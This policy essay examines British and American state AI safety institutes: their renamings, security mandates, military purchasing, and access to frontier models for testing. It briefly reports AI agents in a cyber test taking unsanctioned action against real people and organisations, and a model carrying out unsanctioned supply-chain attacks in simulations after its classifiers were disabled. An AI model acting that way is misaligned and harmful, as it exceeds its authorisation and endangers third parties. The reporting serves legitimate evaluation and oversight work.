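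Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN that security and transparency were "mutually reinforcing pillars" of public confidence. He argued that if the government ignored the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms would make the decisions about that data instead.

Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worried about the security work itself. She thought the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory showed a growing interest in using frontier models for defence. Hackers can exploit weaknesses in these models, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might study these dangers, but warned against superficial checks that would clear a system before it was ready. She wanted evaluations to be independent of partnerships with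 industry. On the day of the renaming, ministers also announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services and economic growth.

The government replied that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and wrote in the Commons record for *Monday 24th February 2025* that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". A departmental spokesperson went further, telling UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

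The spokesperson was wrong about bias, because in 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" in a box headed "Evaluation priorities". Rishi Sunak had promised that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In its third progress report, AISI announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts. The spokesperson was right about freedom of speech, which was not in the box. Hogarth was also partly right, because most of the early priorities concerned misuse, safeguards and loss of control. But security was never the whole remit, since AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* named societal impacts alongside national security.

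### The research before and after

The published research is a better check on whether the work changed. AISI's list of posts about its research and partnerships has 25 from before the renaming and about 70 from then until late October 2026. The table compares the societal topics ministers promised in 2023 with these later posts.

| Topic promised in 2023 | Work published after the renaming |
|---|---|
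| Psychological impacts | A paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear |
| Manipulation and persuasion | The large persuasion study, and a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | A study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters |
| Privacy harms | No post with privacy in its title, though the joint test of agents covered data leaks |
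| Biased outputs and reasoning | No post with bias in its title |
| Systemic discrimination | No post with discrimination in its title |

At least four of the later posts are about how AI influences people, compared with only one of the earlier 25, which studied whether people want AI to seem human. The institute also set up a team to study AI's effects on society. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's first priorities as overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and financial instability.

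Some of AISI's results have little to do with hostile states. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that more than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Reassuringly, using AI models may not increase people's belief in misinformation any more than searching the internet themselves, according to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

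Bias, discrimination and privacy are missing from the titles before and after the renaming. Titles are a crude measure, since the institute does not publish all its methods and could have tested for bias as part of a wider evaluation. But they suggest that the renaming mostly confirmed an existing gap, which supports Kyle's claim that the work would not change. They also suggest that ministers had let part of the 2023 promise lapse and told the public only when they changed the name.

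The societal topics that survived are easier to describe as threats. The institute warns in its research agenda that manipulation could cause "large-scale social instability", and a financial crash or a power failure would endanger the country. Unfair treatment of job applicants is harder to present as a threat, though a researcher might argue that it breeds unrest. A security mandate therefore encourages staff to look for a threat in whatever they want to study. This is a bad way to choose research, because the wording of a proposal matters more than the number of people it would help.

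In July 2026, Burnham broke up the department responsible for the harms that Kyle had assigned elsewhere. The Cabinet Office announced new departments for the institute and for work on disinformation, but its fact sheet did not mention AI bias.

### The two American renamings

Howard Lutnick explained the first American renaming in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised to keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. It illustrates Wolfers' warning, since Lutnick used "national security" both for rules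 he disliked and for rules he wanted to keep.

Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This requirement protects the public from alarm over speculation. But it makes it harder to prioritise loss of control, because testers can demonstrate some of the abilities it would require but not the disaster itself. The centre was also to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' models. Its partners would include the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

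FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the body's main role seemed "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributed the survival of its core mission to bipartisan support. A month later Carvao described the change as a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. All of them may be right, since a team can run the same tests for a different purpose, and a difference in purpose would become visible when a bad result would hurt an American company.

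The second renaming followed Trump's September 2026 order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order justified the new term as a better description of the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* quotes the order's claim that these systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

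This reason was promotional and unrelated to security. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people, while the order applied its term to everything the law already defined as artificial intelligence. The order gave officials 60 days to propose a new definition, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A centre that studies present-day models now has a name that most researchers would associate with AI that nobody has built.

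Security played a much larger part in the policies that came with the new name. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the accord Trump signed with technology companies the same day called for safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to systems. He then gave the task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to make recommendations.

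Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, criticised this approach in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). He argued that the appointments of Clayton and of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, showed a push to frame model safety as a national-security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. Toh said this framing overshadowed the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An agency that restricts a dangerous toaster normally has to give reasons, which the manufacturer can contest in court, whereas officials who cite national security can often withhold their reasons, and judges tend to defer to them.

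By the standards of securitisation theory, the United States has gone further than Britain. Kyle chose a security conference for his announcement, but the institute gained no emergency powers. The American government has temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic and has asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American officials have reviewed them. These steps are much closer to the exceptional measures the theory describes. The British body has "security" in its title and the American one does not, so a body's name is a poor guide to its use of security powers.

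### The case for a security mandate

To judge whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents would help a terrorist, testers need to know which steps amateurs usually fail at. A list of those steps would itself be dangerous, so a university cannot easily keep one. A state body can get the list from defence scientists, store it securely and discuss test results with people who know which groups are trying to make such weapons. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* mentions close work with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. A body that avoided close work with the security services would lose much of this help.

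The argument is decisive for weapons, but it applies to only part of a typical security remit. Banks and victims know a lot about fraud, and many cybersecurity tests use no state secrets. Lutnick's own instructions put the American centre in charge of unclassified evaluations.

Supporters can also appeal to interests everyone shares, since an engineered disease or an attack on the water supply could hit anyone. A ruined economy or a collapsed government would make any other injustice much harder to correct. These are good reasons to fund work on the worst harms first.

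A threat to everyone can still hurt some people much more than others. In England, the death rate from Covid between March and May 2020 was more than twice as high in the most deprived areas as in the least deprived, according to the Office for National Statistics. A security team that wants to protect the whole population therefore has to study differences between groups. For example, testing whether a chatbot gives worse emergency advice in Bengali than in English is part of both bias and security research.

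Security budgets may also last longer than others. The UK institute began under a Conservative prime minister and continued under two Labour ones, even after its parent department ceased to exist. The American centre survived the return of a president who repealed much of his predecessor's AI policy. Politicians find it hard to explain closing a body that looked for bioweapons. A programme on fairness has fewer defenders when the government changes, and its researchers might lose years of work.

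The evidence that a security mission helps a safety body survive is weaker than it looks, because both bodies also offered help to industry, which may have protected them just as well. A security mission doesn't guarantee generous funding either. The American centre has one, and its budget is about $10 million. Security money can also depend on the wishes of whoever defines the threat, so a centre may keep its staff but lose control over what they study.

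A narrow mandate is practical even without a need for secrecy, because a hundred technical staff can't test every product for every kind of harm, and experts in microbiology may not be good at studying recruitment. If the institute tried to do everything, ministers might get twenty shallow studies instead of one reliable warning. Kyle could reasonably ask other bodies to study bias, as long as they had the people, money and access to do it.

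### The costs of a security mandate

Secrecy can spread well beyond dangerous details. In its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, research that could help make both medicines and weapons, and says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims. AISI has still published some work on the subject, including two studies of biological AI models and tools in October 2026. The agenda describes three ways for research to have an effect, none of which involves the public: informing governments, developing international protocols and helping developers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page says the mission is to equip "governments" with a scientific understanding of AI risks, whereas the founders had wanted to keep all of humanity from being surprised by AI.

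The institute's record shows that a security body can be open about embarrassing things. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and it later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had behaved as it did. An agency that used security mainly to protect its reputation could easily have cited it as a reason to stay silent. But this openness depends on the people in charge, and a later director could end it without changing the mandate.

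A security mandate usually filters out projects on everyday harms before anyone adds up the harms' total effect. The UK institute gives priority to harm that is "severe and widespread" or threatens national security. Hiring software that handled 5 million applications a year and wrongly rejected 2% of them would produce 100,000 unfair rejections a year, but no single one would be a national emergency. A researcher who proposed to study the software might have to make the absurd argument that it endangered the state, or give up. A better rule would let staff propose studying a harm because of its total effect, even if each case was small.

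A focus on national security also encourages states to see one another's progress as a danger. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, a country arms itself for protection, its rivals feel threatened and arm themselves too, and everyone ends up less safe. Lutnick asked the American centre to assess "the state of international AI competition" as well as the dangers of particular systems. In 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. The result helps defenders estimate what attackers can do. But a politician who wants American companies to move faster can use almost any such result, by arguing either that a large lead is worth extending or that a small one leaves no time for more tests.

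The rivalry exists whatever a safety body is called, as defenders of the security framing would point out, and a government that ignored a hostile state's progress would be negligent. A safety body can still avoid adding to the rivalry by publishing safeguards that help every country and by judging foreign models on the same tests as domestic ones. Kyle's instruction to test models "wherever they come from" is sound for this reason. If a tester publishes the flaws of Chinese models in detail but reports those of American models only in private, readers will get a false picture of which products are safe.

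### The state as a military customer

Governments also buy frontier AI for their armed forces. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is 20 times the American centre's annual budget. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI the same year that listed defence and security among the areas where the government might use the company's models.

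A military customer may want some of the abilities that a safety tester is looking for. A model that can break into well-protected networks is dangerous to hospitals but useful to an army that plans to attack enemy computers. Officials might then hesitate to tell the developer to remove the ability, or to tell hospitals how serious the danger is. A bad finding about a model already in military use would also embarrass the people who bought it.

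Intelligence agencies have faced a similar conflict for decades, because a flaw in common software lets them spy on others but leaves their own citizens exposed. The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. Hackers obtained and published its tool for doing so, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to spread around the world. The attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts and, officials estimated, led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so hospitals that had not installed it shared the blame. But the agency had put those patients at risk for years by keeping the flaw secret.

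This matters to the UK institute because its partner, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Under rules GCHQ published in 2018, it discloses flaws by default, and anyone who wants to keep one secret has to make the case. An AI safety body could adopt the same rule. Staff who found a dangerous ability in a model would report it to the developer unless an official outside the defence ministry gave a written reason not to.

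Military demand can also improve safety. Soldiers could die if a model misread a map or followed an enemy's hidden instructions, so a defence ministry has a strong reason to insist on reliability. A buyer with $200 million can also demand repairs that a safety body can only request. But the customer's interests don't cover everything the public needs. An army might insist that a surveillance tool never crash, yet care little whether it wrongly identifies innocent people. Khlaaf's case for independent evaluation is therefore strongest when the government is the buyer. The safety body should not certify models for military use, and the officials who buy such models should have no say in what it reports about the civilian versions.

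### Tests for a mandate

How a safety body handles conflicts between security and other public interests shows a good deal about security's place in its mandate.

| What to check | Security is one part of the public interest | Security has replaced the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Staff can study a serious harm that has no enemy behind it | Every proposal needs a hostile state, a criminal or a weapon |
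| Excluded harms | A named body with access to the models studies them | Nobody with access studies them |
| Faults on one's own side | Staff report faults in models that their own government buys or promotes | Only foreign models get bad reports |
| Secrecy | An official records why each item is secret and reviews the decision | Whole subjects stay secret indefinitely |
| Costs | Ministers explain what they gave up for security | Ministers treat the words "national security" as a complete answer |
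| Complaints | People outside government can challenge the choice of priorities | Only ministers and security officials can |

The UK institute passes the first test, since it studies emotional dependence and loss of control. It fails the second on bias, because Kyle passed the subject to programmes that were not testing frontier models. The third result is mixed. In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which British ministers want businesses to use, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, but there is no comparable published finding about a model used by the British armed forces. On secrecy, the institute avoids the worst result, because it publishes some of its research on biological risks. But its research agenda doesn't explain who decides what to withhold, or whether anyone reviews those decisions later.

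The American centre's instructions are worse because they give priority to demonstrable threats, direct special attention to adversaries' models and make nobody responsible for the harms they leave out. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't check whether it reports faults in American models.

The test on complaints is the hardest for both bodies to meet. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) proposes six questions for judging authority over AI, including whether the people affected by a decision can effectively contest it. Rost treats each question as a separate requirement, so excellent work on bioweapons would not make up for failing this one. Neither the British letter nor the American statement gives a rejected job applicant, or anyone else, a way to challenge the body's priorities. A mandate could let an outside panel hear such challenges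 and require the director to answer them in public, even if part of the evidence had to stay secret.

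## Getting access to models without the power to demand it

A safety body can have a sound mandate and the secret information it needs but still have no models to test, because developers control the computers that frontier models run on. Only the developer can switch off a model's safeguards, open its training records or delay its release while outsiders finish their work. The UK institute would need new legislation to demand any of this, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

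Cooperation has served the institute well. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. But the conclusions testers can draw depend on what the developer has given them.

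### What each level of access can show

If testers ask a model to break into a simulated company network 100 times and the public version succeeds twice, they know that a criminal with an ordinary account could sometimes get a working attack. The 98 failures prove much less, because the model may lack the skill or a filter may have stopped it. If the developer then supplies a version without safeguards and it succeeds 60 times, testers can conclude that the model is good at these attacks and that the safeguards prevent about 97% of them (58 out of 60). They can also warn that anyone who stole the model or got round the filters would have a far more dangerous tool than the public version.

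A result without safeguards can mislead people in the other direction. For the tests in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute turned off the model's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block unauthorised attacks. It did the same with a later version, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. A hospital that wants to know what an ordinary customer could do to its network also needs a test with the safeguards on.

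Internal records help to explain a result. If a model met the test questions during training, a high score may reflect memory more than skill, and testers would need the training data to find out. The developer's own test records would show whether it had published only the good results. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add error data, version histories and interviews with staff. They quote a warning that evaluators who see only what a developer chooses to show are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Some evidence is outside the developer's control. When a bank builds a chatbot on a frontier model, for example, the bank holds any complaints and error logs it has collected.

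The timing of access also matters. Testers who see a model early can influence its training, but the finished model may behave differently from the one they tested. A week before launch, the model is nearly final, but the developer can do little in response to the findings except adjust the filters or postpone the release. A body that can test a model only once should probably ask to do it at this later stage, because a warning about the actual product is more useful to the public than one about an earlier version.

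Testers also need time. If 100 independent attempts produce no dangerous answer, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%, because a model with a 3% rate would still pass all 100 attempts about one time in twenty. If 3,000 attempts produce none, that upper limit falls to about 0.1%. A team that manages 100 attempts a day needs one day for the first result and a month for the second. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a product that received a million such requests would give about 1,000 dangerous answers. A developer that allows only a few days for testing therefore limits how rare a fault the testers can rule out.

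### What developers have promised

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the Frontier AI Taskforce early or priority access to their models. A month later, seven American companies promised the White House that outside experts would help test their systems before release. At the Bletchley summit that November, leading developers agreed that governments had a role in testing new models before and after release. None of these pledges specified how early a government would get a model, which version it would get or how long it would have access, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them.

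The British government later signed a memorandum with each of the three companies. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to continue their research on the capabilities and risks of AI systems, but Anthropic did not promise to hand over any model. OpenAI committed to even less five months later in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), under which the collaboration "may" include an expanded partnership with the institute and a new programme for sharing technical information.

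Google DeepMind went furthest by agreeing, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months and does not define "priority", which could mean access before the public, before other governments or before other researchers. All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding.

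Testing comes after adoption in each of these documents. Anthropic and the government began with better online public services, while OpenAI and the government began with AI in government and business and then turned to infrastructure. Google DeepMind planned to offer "Gemini for Government", develop a version of its model based on England's national curriculum, and give British researchers early access to its scientific tools. The Australian government has a similar non-binding arrangement with Anthropic and hopes it will attract investment as well as improve safety.

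The government tried to keep these agreements separate from its purchasing. It stated that the memorandum with Google would neither help nor harm the company in competing for contracts, and included shorter disclaimers in the other two. Anthropic has since announced that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology selected it to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website, and that this work builds on its memorandum. OpenAI's GPT-4o was already sorting responses to public consultations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. The department that needed models for its testers also wanted products from the same companies. This is not evidence of a favour in return for access, but Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raises the possibility that officials who depend on a company's tools will treat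 it more leniently.

The American agreements are closer in content to testing contracts. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed on a framework for giving the US centre access to major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements built partly on the companies' earlier voluntary commitments, as SoS-VO's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains. The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release. By then the centre had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Such agreements are a weak guarantee of any particular test because officials can rewrite them after an election.

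Outsiders find it hard to check whether developers keep these promises. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same access before release that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in a written answer that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. Ministers are apparently more willing to disclose access when the news is good. Five months later another minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, before their release.

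### The withheld models of September 2026

The export restrictions of June 2026 had already shown that the US government could overrule a developer. They cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that the company had not let the UK institute test the model before the launch, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Testers whom a developer turns away can usually buy an account and study the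 public version, but the institute could not do this because Mythos 5.1 had no public version.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, explained the exclusion in a letter to the Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee's chair had already complained on 7 September about a two-month delay in arranging a meeting with him (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra. His account fits the experience of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which began testing Mythos 5 that month after long talks but did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

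On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the American government had reversed its position, and the next day Narayan confirmed in London that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

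Much of this story comes from people who did not give their names:

| Claim | Confirmed on the record | Unnamed sources or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 | The institute's letter | Earlier report in the Financial Times |
| The White House asked developers to wait for an American review | Nobody | Two people who spoke to Politico and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
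| The White House request caused the Mythos 5.1 exclusion | Nobody | A statement by LBC, a British broadcaster |
| Washington dropped its request | Nobody in Washington | The Telegraph |
| The institute was testing the latest models in October | Narayan | None needed |

The White House request is fairly well supported because officials of both governments described it. A Reuters report carried by CNA said the White House and the two companies had not responded to questions, and Business Standard reported that OpenAI later declined to comment to Bloomberg. The reason for the Mythos 5.1 exclusion is much less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to the White House request. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given no explanation, although it had told the institute that no other foreigners had the model. If the American policy covered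 every new frontier model, someone must have cleared GPT-6 Astra for the British testers or made an exception. Anthropic could also have made the decision itself after the trouble in June.

The evidence that the Trump administration changed its mind comes mainly from The Telegraph. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded when Reuters followed up the story, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. But Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to secure a breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which implies that access had not continued as normal.

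Narayan's confirmation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the only model he named was Google's and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that OpenAI is cooperating, because outsiders could not normally disable the safeguards on its models. Those results do not cover Anthropic.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. By then the institute had gone without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, and Narayan did not say whether it had received the model. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

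The British government had a promise from the United States as well as from the companies. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the two countries promised to advance the partnership between their testing bodies and improve understanding of the most advanced models. That wording allows American officials to review a model first, provided the British testers eventually get it. But a delay of a few weeks can make a test useless if the developer releases the model in the meantime. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the episode also raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models. At the time, the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI security, so foreigners could not judge what an American review involved.

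### Goodwill, contracts, purchasing and law

A government that wants more reliable access has several options, and it can combine them.

| Way to secure access | Cost to the state | Reach over foreign companies | Effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Little money, but the body must remain a welcome partner | Any willing company whose home government agrees | Staff may volunteer problems, but the company chooses what to leave out |
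| Contract | Payment, or something else the company values | Companies that want what the state offers | Good on the items listed, more guarded on the rest |
| Purchasing condition | Higher prices or fewer bidders | Companies that sell to the state | Good on products for sale, weak on unreleased models |
| Legal duty | Parliamentary time, enforcement staff and perhaps delayed products | Companies that do business in the country | Complete answers to required questions, with lawyers checking them |
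| EU evaluation power | Specialist staff and formal procedures | Companies that put models on the EU market | Similar to any legal duty, with large fines for refusal |

A contract could specify what the memoranda leave vague, such as which version of the model is tested, for how many weeks, and how much notice the developer must give before a release. In return, the state could offer money or expert testing that the company cannot get elsewhere. A company that broke the contract might owe damages. But a British contract cannot make an American company defy an American export order, and a careful company would insist on a clause excusing it if such an order were issued.

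Purchasing gives a government some influence over developers without a new law. The government could require every company that sells it AI to let the safety body test its models, a condition that would not favour any bidder. The condition has to be in the contract from the start. In Michigan, the state's Auditor General asked for data from an unemployment agency's algorithmic system, but the agency relied on an outside supplier and failed to provide complete and timely data, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. The government's influence also depends on how much it spends. A developer with £30 billion in annual sales would lose only a third of 1% of its sales by giving up £100 million of British government business, and it might accept that loss to avoid setting a precedent.

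Britain has little else to bargain with. It hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*. Its best assets are a large market, the institute's expertise and the secret knowledge that makes weapons tests possible.

A law could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. Ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the rules had stalled. American states have moved faster, and from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce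 Department. These measures would give private auditors access to models, so a state safety body would also need a right to see the results.

The main weakness of a national law is that a company can leave the market. If the US government forbade what the British government required, the company could obey both only by not offering the model in Britain. British users would then lose the product, though they would also avoid some of its risks. A duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had not offered it to anyone there. Ministers could write a broader duty covering every frontier model made by a company that does business in Britain, but enforcing it would mean punishing the company over a product it had never sold there.

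The European Union has the clearest legal power to demand access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when documents don't establish whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it needs to investigate a risk on a European scale. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty applies to developers anywhere in the world that put a model on the European market.

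This power is less useful before a release, because the Act generally exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. The Commission has also had it only since August 2026, too short a time to show how companies will respond. ENISA's months of negotiation over Mythos 5 show that a strong regulator in Brussels does not automatically get a model to every European body that wants one, but they are not evidence against the power itself, which belongs to the Commission.

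### Does compulsion make developers less candid?

The usual argument for relying on goodwill is that a company tells a partner more than it tells an inspector. Testers often don't know what to ask, but an engineer who trusts them may mention that a model did something odd last week, which nobody drafting a statute could have known to ask about. Testers also need the developer's engineers to remove safeguards and set the model up properly, and reluctant engineers can be slow.

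The institute's record supports part of this defence. Developers have given it models without safeguards, and it has found serious faults in them. But voluntary access does not guarantee openness. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what outside evaluators could learn about their models and demanded results on very short deadlines. A company that is open about one model can also withhold the next.

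Whether testers learn more under a voluntary system or a legal requirement depends on how many companies cooperate and how much each discloses. Suppose five developers each know of ten serious problems. If four cooperate voluntarily and disclose nine each, the testers learn of 36. If a law makes all five answer but each discloses only seven, the testers learn of 35. The totals are almost equal, but under the voluntary system the testers learn nothing about the fifth developer. That developer may well have refused because its problems were worse, in which case the public would be better off with the law.

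American aviation has combined voluntary reporting with compulsory investigation for half a century. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. The aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend people who promptly report an unintentional violation, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence. Compulsory investigation has evidently not stopped people from volunteering information. AI companies might behave differently, since pilots are individuals with their own licences to protect, but it is still useful that NASA receives the reports and has no power to punish anyone.

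A government could divide the work on AI in the same way. A law would guarantee the safety body a minimum: notice of a release, a fixed number of weeks for testing, a version of the model without safeguards, and truthful answers to written questions. A separate regulator would enforce it. The safety body would keep its informal conversations with engineers, and the law could stop the regulator from punishing a company solely on the basis of a fault the company had volunteered. Developers would then have less reason to fear the testers, who would keep the guaranteed minimum even if a company stopped cooperating.

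The belief that compulsion always produces worse information is therefore unproven, and nobody can test it directly until the European power has been in use for some years. Developers who cooperate willingly probably do volunteer more useful information that nobody thought to ask for, but a safety body that relies on goodwill cannot get access to a model that the developer, or the developer's government, has decided to withhold.

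### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators and give them "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. On 9 September, while the British were complaining about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had already said it would give "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. It also formed a partnership on evaluation with Accenture, a large consulting company.

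Embedded evaluators could have the best access. Unlike a state body that receives one model for two weeks, they could follow a model through its training, read internal records as staff write them and ask an engineer about a strange result the same day. They would also be harder to mislead with a selection of good results.

Kalkar and colleagues doubt that such evaluators will be independent. They observe that developers who invite or pay for an evaluation control its terms, including which tests take place and what the public learns. Disagreements over publishing the findings arose soon after the promises. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the developers' own staff, so the two groups may share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that might gain from a larger role for outside evaluators,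 but their point about terms still holds, since even an evaluator who works in a developer's offices needs the developer's permission to be there.

They propose that the evaluator, not the developer, should specify what information an evaluation needs, in a written plan before testing begins. An oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes with binding decisions. The evaluator could also report that the evidence was insufficient to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records. The binding parts need legal backing, but a state safety body could adopt the rest immediately by writing down what it asks for before each test and recording what the developer refuses.

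Before relying on an embedded evaluator's findings, a state body should find out who chose the evaluator, who can end the arrangement and whether the evaluator may speak to officials without the company's permission. It could also ask to send its own staff to the company to see the internal records for themselves. The UK institute's founders planned for loans in the other direction, with companies lending employees to the institute. The White House would probably want a say before British government employees worked at an American AI company.

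## Keeping the body from serving the developers

A state AI safety body gets its models and many of its staff from developers. Its testers may talk to a developer's engineers every day and never meet a pensioner who has lost money to an AI scam. Over the years, the body could come to serve the companies without anybody breaking a rule. Political scientists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the public body that oversees it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests.

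Some attempts to capture a regulator are crude. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. Federal investigators found that the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies, according to *Regulatory Capture* (2026). The Obama administration abolished the agency. A government can ban gifts fairly easily, so a safety body has more to fear from capture that doesn't involve them.

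### How an industry captures a public body

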